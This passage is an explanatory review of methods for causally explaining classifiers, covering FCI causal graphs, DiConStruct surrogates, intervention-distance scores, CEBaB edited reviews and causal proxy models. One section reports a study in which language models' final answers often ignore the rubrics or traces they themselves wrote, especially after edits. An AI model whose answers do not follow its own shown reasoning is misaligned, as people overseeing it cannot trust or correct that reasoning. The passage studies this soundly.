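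They then left the horizontal bar off the list of features, to imitate an expert who forgets an important feature, and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the output. The table shows how often the output is positive with and without each shape. These percentages are calculated from the published equations, assuming that the network detects every shape correctly. Under that assumption, the output is positive only when both bars are present, a rule that would be right 78.1% of the time, close to the reported accuracy.

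| Shape | Output positive if present | Output positive if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 80% | 0% |
| Triangle | 62% | 22% |
| Circle | 36% | 36% |

Drawing a triangle on an image would not change the classifier's output, even though triangles look important. We can infer this from the circles, without drawing anything. About 53% of images with a circle have a triangle, compared with 30% of the rest. If triangles caused positive outputs, images with circles would get positive outputs more often, but they don't. So triangles don't cause the output, and the output doesn't cause triangles either. That leaves only a hidden common cause, which is the missing horizontal bar, and FCI correctly returned triangle ↔ output. FCI also correctly identified the vertical bar as a possible cause of the output.

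This depended on someone recording the circles. If the list had contained only vertical bars and triangles, no test would have separated any pair, and FCI would have returned "possible cause" for both. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be uninformative in this way, and say that background knowledge about which features can affect which others may help.

### Which features matter, but not how much

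Even a correct edge has no equation attached. In the simulation, the effect of the vertical bar depends on what the tester does:

- Comparing ordinary images with and without the bar gives a difference of 80 percentage points in how often the output is positive.
- Setting the bar before the other shapes are drawn, so that horizontal bars still respond to it, gives 72 points.
- Drawing or erasing the bar in finished images gives 42 points, because it only matters in the 42% of images that have a horizontal bar.

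The graph is compatible with all of these numbers, and with zero. Suppose a different classifier's output depended only on horizontal bars. Vertical bars would still make a positive output more likely, because they make horizontal bars more likely. FCI would return the same graph, even though editing the vertical bar in a finished image would never change the output.

A single arrow can also combine a claim about the world with one about the classifier. For instance, an arrow from a patient's age to a diagnosis might mean that the classifier detects age, or only that older patients have more of something else the classifier detects.

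Yang, Ejaz and colleagues have since developed neural causal models that obey a given partial ancestral graph and supply the equations it lacks. But many SCMs fit the same graph, and these models represent all of them. Choosing one, as Moreira and colleagues do when they distil a classifier into a full SCM, requires further assumptions or experiments.

### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. They trained a network to sort 3,538 photographs into nine groups, such as sparrows, gulls and woodpeckers, and it was right on 86.57% of the test photographs. Each photograph came with 312 yes/no annotations, which the team merged into 26 features. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each feature was identified as a cause or possible cause of the network's prediction. Size, eye colour and bill shape were identified most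 often.

Sani and colleagues did the same for a network that detects pneumonia, using 239 chest X-rays and seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. The network was 74.55% accurate on about 50 held-out images. The stable possible causes across 100 resamples were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). They call this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

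The accuracy figures are for the networks, and the graphs have no score because nobody knows the correct graph for either network. A plausible list of features is only weak evidence that a graph is correct. A network that detected the hospital's X-ray machine instead of the disease might produce the same list, since its output would still be correlated with the disease and therefore with the findings.

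There are also specific reasons to doubt both results. In an earlier version of the paper, Sani and colleagues reported wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as the most stable causes in the bird experiment, with the same data and the same network accuracy. The main procedural change was the threshold for the independence tests, which went from 0.05 to 0.00001. At a lower threshold, FCI requires stronger evidence of an association to keep an edge. None of the original top three causes is in the new top three, although a passage in the later version still names wing shape and wing pattern. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), a medical application of FCI, also found that edges and their directions changed between thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

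The problem with the X-ray experiment is how the team chose the images. The 119 controls were X-rays whose reports listed no findings, so each presumably has a zero for all seven features, and any X-ray with a finding must then be a pneumonia case. This creates a link between the findings and the diagnosis that wouldn't exist among ordinary patients, many of whom have effusions without pneumonia. FCI can in principle account for this kind of selection, but Sani and colleagues set the issue aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

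### Comparison with feature attribution

Sani and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on both networks. On images, these methods highlight the regions that contributed to a prediction. Here they marked the bird, or large parts of the lung, which doesn't show whether the network responds to the shape of a wing or its pattern. A graph can distinguish the two because wing shape and wing pattern are separate columns in the table.

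That advantage comes from the annotations, since an attribution method that used the same 26 features could also list wing shape and wing pattern separately. The comparison also uses only a few example images with default settings, and had no known answer to check the methods against. LIME does at least query the network on altered images, which FCI never does.

The stronger argument against attribution concerns hidden causes. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, divide a prediction among the features according to how much each one adds to various combinations of the others. Sani and colleagues consider a causal version of them and a model whose output is

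```
Ŷ = μ₀·Z1·Z3 + μ₁·Z1 + μ₂·Z2
```

If Z3 is unrecorded and Z1 is at its average, the method gives Z1 a value of zero. The correct value is −½·μ₀ times the covariance of Z1 and Z3, which is usually not zero, so a missing feature can distort the attribution. However, a zero for one image doesn't mean a feature is irrelevant in general, because even in a plain linear model with nothing hidden, every feature at its average gets a Shapley value of zero.

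### Assumptions in place of experiments

Sani and colleagues learn their graphs from observational data alone, though they note that simulated interventions may be more informative. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because they add assumptions, mainly faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph rather than a coincidence.

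Classifiers can easily violate faithfulness. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated features is present, and each feature is present in half of all images. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, so FCI deletes the edge between each feature and the output. Yet changing either feature always flips the output, which a tester could see by editing one image.

FCI can cope with missing features, but the ones it is given have to be well defined. The bird data count blue, yellow and red as a single value, so the graph can't show whether the network distinguishes a red bird from a yellow one. Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract features automatically but found no suitable technique, partly because the extracted features often meant nothing to people. *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that identifies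 and annotates the factors before running FCI, but warns that observational data leave ambiguities.

Small datasets also cause problems, because FCI deletes an edge whenever a test fails to find an association. With 239 X-rays, and fewer still once several findings are held fixed, a test can easily miss a real effect. Masses and nodules had little importance in the X-ray graph, but that could be because few of the patients had them. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) lists sample size and the choice of bins for continuous features among the limitations of its FCI method.

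The obvious check is to edit the images. In the earlier version of the paper, Sani and colleagues suggested realistically adding or removing an effusion in X-rays, changing only what the effusion itself would change. They expected generative models to make this feasible soon but did not do it.

They do describe two cases in which people tested a classifier this way. In one, researchers compared photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings, and found that the markings changed how likely a commercial network was to classify a lesion as cancer. In the other, Google's image labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, and the label became "monocular" when someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige. One edited picture proves little about the service in general, but it gives direct evidence about what changed that output, without a causal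 graph. FCI is more useful to an auditor who has a log of predictions but cannot submit new images.

### Scoring a graph against a known one

When the true graph is known, as in a simulation, testers usually measure how far a learned graph is from it with the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the pairs of variables whose edges differ. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) shows why SHD can mislead anyone who wants to predict interventions.

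In their example, X1 causes X2, and both cause Y1, Y2 and Y3. One learned graph has an extra edge from Y1 to Y2, and another reverses the edge between X1 and X2. Each graph has one wrong edge, so both have an SHD of 1.

Their structural intervention distance (SID) instead counts the ordered pairs (i, j) for which the learned graph can give the wrong answer about how setting i affects j. To work out an effect from a graph, they compare cases in which the direct causes of i have the same values. The two graphs then score very differently:

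| Error in the graph | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| Extra arrow from Y1 to Y2 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrow between X1 and X2 reversed | 1 | 8 |

The reversed arrow causes two errors in the effects of X1 and X2 on each other and six more in their effects on the three Ys. It leads the user to hold X2 fixed when estimating the effects of X1 on the Ys, which removes the part of each effect that passes through X2. It also leads the user not to hold X1 fixed when estimating the effects of X2 on the Ys, although X1 is a common cause of X2 and the Ys.

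With p variables there are p(p − 1) ordered pairs, so the share of correct answers is

```
1 − SID / ( p(p − 1) )
```

This is 100% for the graph with the extra arrow and 60% for the one with the reversed arrow. It resembles interventional fidelity with every pair weighted equally and each answer marked right or wrong, whereas SHD doesn't involve interventions. But SID counts a pair as wrong if any data distribution compatible with the true graph would give a wrong answer, however small the error. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) computes a graded score from the two graphs and observational data.

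SID also doesn't penalize extra arrows, because someone who estimates such an arrow's effect from enough data will find that it is zero. This is a problem for explanations, since a reader who has only the graph can't estimate the effect. If FCI had wrongly drawn an arrow from triangles to the output in an otherwise correct graph, the SID would still be zero, although the method should prevent exactly this mistake. The SHD would count the extra arrow. Peters and Bühlmann suggest combining SID with a second measure if extra arrows matter.

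Sani and colleagues report neither distance, and SID in its original form doesn't cover graphs with hidden common causes. For an explanation, though, only the effects on the output matter, and a tester can count those by hand. Of the three recorded shapes in the simulation, FCI was right about the triangle and the circle and left the vertical bar's role undetermined.

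## A classifier distilled into a causal model of concepts

Sani and colleagues learned graphs without equations, so nobody can use them to simulate an intervention. DiConStruct, a method by Moreira and colleagues, distils a classifier into a full SCM, equations included. Its variables are concepts, except the last, which is a copy of the classifier's score. A user can set one concept and see how the surrogate's score changes.

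One intended user is a fraud analyst reviewing online orders. The surrogate for this task has six concepts, such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history", which are easier to understand than a long ranking of raw data fields. *ConceptDistil*, a 2022 method from several of the same researchers, paired a model that predicts concepts with one that imitates the classifier. DiConStruct adds causal arrows between the concepts.

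### From an input to a score

The surrogate takes the same input as the original and works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the input into one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. These numbers, u₁ to u_K, are the exogenous variables.
2. A causal graph, fixed in advance, lists which concepts directly affect each other and the score. Experts can draw it, or a causal discovery algorithm can learn it from data.
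3. Following the arrows, the surrogate computes the probability of each concept from its direct causes and its own u. It computes the score last.

The equations use log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when p is 50% and negative below that. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

```
concept k:  ĉ_k = σ( b_k + logit(u_k) + sum over causes j of  w_jk · logit(ĉ_j) )
score:      ŷ   = σ( b_y              + sum over causes j of  w_jy · logit(ĉ_j) )
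```

Here b is a constant and w is the strength of an arrow. The score has no exogenous variable of its own.

Suppose a suspicious device makes a suspicious delivery more likely, with strength 1, and the two raise the score with strengths 0.5 and 1. All constants are zero. For one order, the network outputs a u with log-odds of −2 for the device and 0 for the delivery. The device has log-odds of −2 (a probability of 12%), and so does the delivery, because 0 + 1 × (−2) = −2. The score's log-odds are 0.5 × (−2) + 1 × (−2) = −3, which is a fraud probability of 5%.

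In the global variant of DiConStruct, every case has the same arrow strengths. In the local variant, additional networks compute the strengths for each case from the exogenous variables and the original classifier's score for that case.

### Training and the two conditions

Moreira and colleagues train all the parts together by minimising a loss with three terms:

```
L = L_D + β · L_C + γ · L_E
```

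The distillation loss L_D grows as the surrogate's score departs from the original's. L_C grows as each ĉ departs from the label for that concept. L_E penalizes dependence among the exogenous variables, and β and γ weight the last two terms.

To compute the penalty, they shuffle each exogenous variable separately across a batch of cases, so that one case's u₁ ends up beside another's u₂. This breaks any link between the variables. A discriminator, another small network, learns to distinguish the real combinations from the shuffled ones. If it succeeds, the variables must be linked, and the penalty rises.

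The penalty helps meet the first of two conditions for the explanations to be valid, exogenous independence. The exogenous variables of different concepts must be independent, because dependence between them would suggest a common cause missing from the model. For example, a stolen identity might lead to both a suspicious email address and a suspicious delivery.

However, the penalty can hide a missing cause. If stolen identities make the two concepts occur together, L_C pushes the surrogate to reproduce that correlation. With independent exogenous variables, the surrogate can only do so through the arrows, so it may represent the email address as a cause of the delivery. Moreira and colleagues also don't report how independent the variables became.

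The other condition is concept completeness, which means the concepts must carry all the information needed to reproduce the original classifier's output. Better causal discovery doesn't help when a concept is missing, because it only finds arrows between the concepts already listed.

High fidelity doesn't prove completeness either. A concept's value can be any probability, and the network that computes it receives the whole input. Values of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean that a bird's eye is probably black, but the difference between them could carry information about the background of the photograph. Researchers call this leakage. Moreira and colleagues expect their causal structure to reduce it somewhat, but they haven't measured it.

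### Setting a concept

To find the effect of a concept in one case, the surrogate follows Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals:

1. Abduction: keep the exogenous variables that the network computed for this case.
2. Action: remove all arrows into the chosen concept and set it to absent or present. In practice this means a low or high value from the training data (the 5th or 95th percentile).
3. Prediction: compute the new score and subtract the old one.

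Moreira and colleagues call the result a total concept effect, but their definition keeps the remaining concepts fixed in the third step. A total effect includes changes that pass through other concepts. In the example above, raising the device's log-odds from −2 to 2 would also raise the delivery's from −2 to 2, and the fraud probability would go from 5% to 95%. With the delivery's log-odds fixed, the fraud probability rises only to 27%.

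The second figure is a controlled direct effect. It is reasonable to compute, and it resembles overwriting one column of a finished record, but the calculation doesn't use the arrows between concepts, the main addition to earlier methods. To choose a matching change to the original's input, a tester would also need to know which effect the surrogate predicts.

### The fidelity figures

Moreira and colleagues tested DiConStruct on two datasets. The first has 11,788 photographs of birds, and the black-box classifier is a neural network that detects warblers. They chose the seven concepts that best predicted its score, including bill shape and back colour. The second dataset comes from an online retailer, and they used only the orders the fraud classifier was most uncertain about. Analysts labelled the concepts on 2,643 orders, and models trained on most of these orders labelled the ones that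 the analysts had not.

Moreira and colleagues compared the surrogate with a concept bottleneck model (Koh and colleagues, 2020), a network that first predicts the concepts and then uses only those predictions to produce its output. The bottleneck model is usually the classifier itself, but they also trained a version to imitate the original classifier. The last row of the table shows an ordinary neural network trained to imitate the original without concepts. Fidelity is one minus the mean absolute error on test data.

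| Surrogate | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Global, with independence penalty | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| Local | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Local, with independence penalty | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Distilled concept bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Plain distilled network | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The best global figures come from versions trained without the penalty, so their training did not enforce the first condition. Adding the penalty worsens the figures by at most half a point, so there seems to be little reason to omit it when the goal is causal explanation.

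These percentages are inflated because most photographs don't show warblers. A surrogate that always answered zero would have an average error equal to the original's mean score. Warblers make up 12.6% of the photographs, so if the mean score matches that rate, this surrogate would have a fidelity of about 87%. Compared with that baseline, the global surrogate removes 55% of the error, the concept bottleneck 52% and the plain network 71%. The difference between the global surrogate and the bottleneck is within the variation that Moreira and colleagues report between rounds of model selection.

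The concepts have a similar problem. On the fraud data, the global surrogate's concept predictions were right 82.6% of the time. But each concept is absent from most of the orders that analysts labelled, and answering "absent" every time would be right about 81.7% of the time. On birds the surrogate did better, at 75.4% compared with 65.9% for always giving the more common answer. (The two comparison figures are averages calculated from the published frequencies of the concepts.)

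This matters for interventions because a user who sets "suspicious device" is setting the surrogate's variable of that name. If the variable tracks suspicious devices poorly, the result isn't really the effect of a suspicious device. Accuracy is a coarse measure for rare concepts, though. A network trained only to predict the concepts was about as accurate but still ranked orders much better than chance.

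### The local variant receives the answer

The local variant's 98.8% is hard to interpret because its input includes the number it is supposed to predict. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that this explains its advantage. On a second fraud classifier, built from decision trees with the program LightGBM, the plain distilled network reached only 90.8% fidelity, while the local surrogates stayed above 99%.

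In principle, a local surrogate could match the original perfectly and still be completely wrong about interventions. Suppose it has one concept, with log-odds of 2 in some case, and the original's score is 90%, or log-odds of 2.2. Setting the arrow's strength to 2.2 / 2 = 1.1 reproduces the score exactly. If the score were 10%, a strength of −1.1 would work equally well. Both matches are possible even if the original doesn't use the concept.

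Suppose the concept is then set to absent, with log-odds of −2. In the 90% case the strength stays at 1.1, so the surrogate's score falls to 10%. The surrogate therefore predicts an effect of −80 percentage points when the true effect is zero. Nothing suggests that the trained surrogates were this bad, but their fidelity can't rule it out.

Using the score as an input can be legitimate when the surrogate only has to explain a score that is already known, as when an analyst asks why an order scored 90%. But then the surrogate's ability to match the score is no evidence that its explanation is correct.

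### Similar fidelity, different effects

The global variant doesn't receive the score, but its fidelity is also a poor measure of its causal content. Moreira and colleagues trained it with graphs from three causal discovery algorithms and with a "trivial" graph that has no arrows between concepts. On the bird data, fidelity was 93.8% with the trivial graph and 94.3% with the best discovered graph. On the fraud data, it was 96.4% and 96.6%. Fidelity barely differs between these graphs, even though they represent different causal relations between concepts.

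Moreira and colleagues suggest that teams with domain experts draw a graph, train the surrogate, and revise the graph if fidelity and concept accuracy are low. The team can stop once both are high and the exogenous variables are independent. A graph with the wrong arrows could pass the fidelity check easily, since a graph with no arrows between concepts does.

Two surrogates of the same fraud network gave very different effects for removing a concept, although both used the trivial graph and had fidelity above 90% and concept accuracy above 73%. In one, removing a given concept had nearly the same effect on every order. In the other, the effects were spread between −1 and 1, the widest range possible, so at most one of the surrogates can be right about how the fraud network responds.

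Moreira and colleagues present this as a difference in diversity, and they measure the diversity of every surrogate's effects to check that its explanations are specific to each case. But varied effects are only better if the original classifier's responses vary in the same way. Testing that requires changing some inputs and running the original classifier again, which they didn't do for any predicted effect. All their fidelity figures are observational.

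With birds, a tester could edit a photograph to turn the bird's back black and compare the change in the classifier's score with the surrogate's prediction. A similar test is harder for fraud because analysts may call a device suspicious for several reasons, each involving different data fields, and the classifier could respond differently to each.

### The case for the method

DiConStruct doesn't change the original classifier, so a company can get explanations in terms of concepts without the lower recall of a concept bottleneck model. When set to flag 5% of legitimate orders by mistake, the original fraud network caught 63.4% of the fraudulent ones, while the bottleneck model caught 47.5%. At the same error rate on the warbler task, the original classifier identified 79.1% of warblers and the bottleneck model 67.3%.

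The surrogate is also easier to test than Sani and colleagues' graphs because it predicts a number for each concept in each case, so a single edited photograph could be enough to refute it. In principle, an analyst can find the original classifier's biases by reading the surrogate.

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They call completeness a strong assumption that many tasks may not satisfy, and suggest adding unnamed concepts to cover missing information. People have to define the concepts and label at least some examples. Every concept is yes or no, which is crude for birds, so "back colour", for example, becomes black or not black.

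### Editing a language model's own steps

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that DiConStruct lacks, but on language models that fill in an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric, before giving a final answer. Many developers ask for this structure in the hope that a person can correct it and the answer will change accordingly. The original model produces the structure, so no distillation is involved, and a tester can edit it and run the same model again.

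In each of the chosen tasks, a fixed rule turns the structure into an answer. In a chemistry task, for instance, the grade is the sum of the points for the rubric items marked true. If a tester flips an item, exactly one new grade is correct.

The table gives averages over twelve models, calculated from the published results. "Before" is how often the model's answer followed from its own structure, and "after" is how often it followed from the edited structure.

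| Task | Edited structure | Before | After | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements about tables | Database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The gap between "before" and "both" that Somov and colleagues emphasise, 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks, overstates the harm from editing, because "both" requires passing a second test as well. A model that failed 20% of the time at random, with or without edits, would score 80% on "before" and 64% on "both". Comparing "before" with "after" is fairer. By that measure, editing did moderate harm on two tasks and little on the chemistry task, and on the table task the answers followed the edited structure more often than the model's own.

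The strongest evidence that models bypass the structure comes from the programming task. From the smallest Qwen 3 model to the largest, consistency rose from 26% to 74% before editing but fell from 26% to 17% after editing. The larger models presumably worked out the output from the program itself and ignored the altered trace. Before the edit, the program and the trace led to the same answer, so consistency could be high even if a model ignored the trace, much as the two features in the opening example were hard to tell apart because they nearly always matched.

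The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected one. This may be partly because Somov and colleagues could only make corrections in cases where the model had got the structure wrong, and those cases are probably harder.

Of the three remedies they tried, telling the model to trust the edited structure had mixed results. Letting it pass the structure to a program that computed the answer nearly closed the gap in most cases, which they take as evidence that models had often struggled with the calculation. But a model that had been ignoring the structure would also improve, as long as it copied the structure correctly, because the program's answer depends on whatever structure it receives.

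The third remedy was to train models on pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed the edit. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of chemistry cases that passed both tests from 52% to 73%. On factual claims, the same training raised consistency before editing from 72% to 93%, but the share that passed both tests went from 31% to 29%, so checking only unedited cases would have greatly overstated the benefit.

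All twelve were open models from families that were no longer leading by 2026, and Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. The percentages may well differ for newer systems.

### Running the original on generated images

An image classifier doesn't produce a list of concepts that a tester can edit. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (2025) gets around this by turning changed concepts back into an image. It has three parts:

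- a causal model of the concepts, which determines how the others respond when someone sets one of them
- a generator α, which produces an image from the concepts z and everything else in the picture, w
- the original classifier h, which runs on the generated image

To explain one prediction, the framework sets a concept and calculates the probability that the prediction changes to some other output y′:

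```
P(output becomes y′) = sum over z* of  P(z*) × [ 1 if h( α(z*, w) ) = y′, otherwise 0 ]
```

Each z* is a possible set of concept values after the change, and P(z*) is its probability given what was true of the original image. Concepts downstream of the change can respond to it, unlike in DiConStruct's definition. There is also no surrogate whose fidelity to the classifier needs to be measured.

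The demonstration uses photographs of celebrities and a classifier that predicts whether a person is young. In two example photographs, adding glasses didn't change either prediction. Giving the man grey hair was enough for the classifier to label him old.

This moves the risk of error to the causal model and the generator. The paper acknowledges that no amount of data can fully determine the causal model's equations, so it also describes how to calculate a range of probabilities when several sets of equations fit the data.

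The generator causes a more practical problem. The framework assumes that w is independent of the concepts, but the demonstration uses the whole original photograph as w, including the person's hair and face. The generator is supposed to change the requested concepts and otherwise stay close to the photograph. If it also adds wrinkles when it turns hair grey, because the two often appear together in its training data, the classifier may be responding to the wrinkles.

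Images like these could still provide the missing test of DiConStruct. A tester could set the same concept in the surrogate and in the generator, run the classifier on the new image, and compare the change in the surrogate's score with the change in the classifier's. To match DiConStruct's definition, the generator would have to keep all the other concepts fixed.

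## Language-model surrogates trained and tested on edited reviews

DiConStruct predicts how a classifier's score would change if a concept changed, but its builders never tested this by changing a concept in an input and rerunning the classifier. Such a test is much easier with short texts, because a person can rewrite a restaurant review so that it complains about the service instead of praising it. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected thousands of such rewrites in *CEBaB* and used them to check the predictions of explanation methods.

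### Changing one aspect of a review

They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable and four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept is positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the review expresses no view on it. Crowdworkers received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative, and had to keep everything else the same. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. These simplified examples show the idea:

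| Review | Food | Service | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | + | − | 4 |
| Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | − | − | 2 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | + | + | 5 |

An edit pair is two versions of a review that differ in the label of only one concept. The difference between their star ratings is the concept's effect on human readers. Running a classifier on both versions and comparing its outputs gives the concept's effect on the classifier, which a surrogate has to reproduce.

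The two effects can differ. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to predict star ratings. The table shows the average change in rating when a concept goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the columns well aligned, and the concepts come in the same order in both. But BERT responds to service about 45% more strongly than readers do. Part of that gap may come from averaging over different sets of pairs. A faithful surrogate of BERT should predict a change of 1.42 stars, even though 0.98 better describes how readers respond.

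### The individual causal concept effect

The individual causal concept effect is the change in a classifier's output when one concept changes and the rest of the diner's experience stays the same. In theory it averages over every review that the diner might then have written. In practice, Abraham and colleagues estimate it from a single rewrite:

```
effect = N(x′) − N(x)

error of E = average over edit pairs of  distance( N(x′) − N(x),  E(x, C, c′) )
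```

N is the classifier, which outputs a probability for each star rating. x is the review before the edit, and x′ is the version in which concept C has the new value c′. E is the explanation method, which has to predict the edit's effect without using x′.

They use three distances between the two lists of changes, treating each list as a vector. L2 is the straight-line distance between the vectors. Cosine distance compares only their directions, and ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions, with 1 for unrelated ones. The third distance is the difference between the vectors' lengths.

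For example, suppose a classifier rates reviews as bad, middling or good. It gives a review the probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for these classes. After an edit that makes the review negative about the food, it gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The true effect of the edit is the difference, (0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the scores for four possible predictions of this effect.

| Predicted effect | L2 | Cosine | Size |
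|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.3) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| (0, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | undefined | 0.71 |

The third prediction has a perfect size score even though its direction is wrong, with worse food improving the rating. L2 penalises errors in both size and direction, so it is the most useful of the three scores for judging a surrogate. But predicting no change scores as well on L2 as the second prediction, which is partly right.

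### Explanation methods against a matched review

Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with two baselines. One baseline takes the difference between two random lists of probabilities. The other searches the data for a different review that already has the desired concept labels, runs the classifier on it, and treats it as if it were the edited version. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

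| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matched review | Another review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Average outputs for each value of the concept | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Regression from the four concepts to the output | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | Sensitivity to a direction inside the network | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
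| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values of concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | A second model trained to ignore the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | Removing the concept from the network's activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The matched review was best on size and close to the best on direction, though it may describe a different restaurant. Only S-Learner had a clearly lower L2 error. On an easier two-class version of the task, the matched review had the lowest L2 error too, at 0.19 compared with 0.31 for S-Learner.

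Perhaps only S-Learner did noticeably better than a method that always predicts "no change". TCAV's predictions pointed in directions unrelated to the true effects, yet its L2 and size errors are nearly equal. This happens when predictions are close to zero, so the true effects probably averaged about 0.8 in size. Always predicting "no change" would then give an L2 error of about 0.8.

CausaLM, INLP, TCAV and ConceptSHAP were at a disadvantage because they don't use the concept's new value. CausaLM and INLP can only simulate removing a concept, so they give the same estimate whether the food becomes good or bad. All four methods were built for somewhat different questions, but their poor scores are still a problem for anyone who uses them to estimate the effect of a specific change.

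S-Learner is a surrogate distilled from the classifier's outputs, with concepts as its inputs. It is much like DiConStruct without arrows between the concepts. Its error of 0.74 is therefore a rare direct measurement of how well a concept-based surrogate predicts the effects of interventions, and it shows that S-Learner predicts them poorly.

### Training on the original's responses to edits

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used the edited reviews for training as well as testing. Their surrogate, P, starts as an exact copy of the black box, N. Training gives P a separate control for each concept, though P is no easier to interpret than N.

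One training objective is ordinary distillation. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two outputs match:

```
L_mimic = CE( N(x), P(x) )
```

A second objective teaches P how N responds to edits, and it comes in two versions. The input version adds a special token t to the review, with a different token for each change, such as "food becomes negative":

```
L_input = CE( N(x′), P(x; t) )
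```

P reads the unedited review and the token, and has to produce the output that N gives for the edited review.

The hidden-state version uses no token. It reserves a block of P's activations for each concept and swaps one block, an operation called an interchange intervention:

```
L_hidden = CE( N(x′), P(x) with the block for C copied from s )
```

Here s is any other review in which C has the desired value. To make the service positive, for example, training works as follows:

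1. Run P on a review that praises the service, and record the numbers in the service block.
2. Run P on the review in question, overwrite its service block with the recorded numbers, and let P finish.
3. Compare the result with N's output on the rewritten review, and adjust P to reduce the difference.

P gets information about the change only from the swapped block, so training leads it to encode the relevant information about the service in that block. In BERT, each block consists of 192 numbers in the tenth of twelve layers. The hidden-state version also trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from its block.

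To explain a new review, the user applies the token or the swap and subtracts N(x) from P's output. The true effect is also calculated by subtracting N(x), so N(x) cancels and the error is the distance between N's output on the edited review and P's output under the matching intervention. Unlike most scores in this literature, this error directly measures how much P and N disagree under intervention.

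### Results for four black boxes

Wu and colleagues tested the surrogates on held-out reviews, none of which had a version in the training data. The black boxes were three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and an LSTM, an older type of network. These are the L2 errors of hidden-state surrogates trained on human edits:

| Black box | Best earlier method | Hidden-state surrogate | Untrained copy |
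|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The surrogates' errors were between a quarter and two fifths lower than those of the best earlier method. For BERT, the input and hidden-state versions had the same error, 0.45. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and block size by comparing scores on the test set, so the errors reported for the hidden-state version are probably slightly too low.

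The last column comes from applying the same swaps to a copy of the black box N before any training. The copy gives the same output as N on every review, so its observational fidelity is perfect, yet its error is about as high as that of predicting no change. The copy would also respond to a rewritten review exactly as N does. The error comes from the intervention map, because no training has made those 192 numbers represent service.

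Training without L_hidden, using only the distillation objective and the small classifiers, hardly helped. The error for BERT was 0.79. Training a block so that a classifier can read the concept from it doesn't make the rest of the network use that block to predict a rating.

To test whether the surrogates did better simply because they had more data, Wu and colleagues gave S-Learner the edited reviews too. Its error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The comparison isn't quite fair, because S-Learner reduces each review to four labels and can't learn how different wordings change the effect. But the result with L_hidden removed also suggests that the benefit comes from training on matched pairs.

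Oddly, they report no observational fidelity. Instead, they compare how accurately N and P predict the true ratings. With BERT, the F1 score (1 is perfect) is 0.70 for N and 0.69 for P. With GPT-2, it is 0.65 for N and 0.68 for P. These scores don't measure how often N and P agree, since two models can have equal scores and still make different mistakes. The GPT-2 surrogate must disagree with GPT-2 on some reviews, because it predicts the ratings better.

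Because the surrogate is accurate, Wu and colleagues see an opportunity for a company to deploy it in place of the black box. It would then be used to explain only its own predictions, which lowers the error from 0.47 to 0.37 for RoBERTa and from 0.54 to 0.42 for the LSTM. Some error remains because swapping a block only approximates running the surrogate on a rewritten review.

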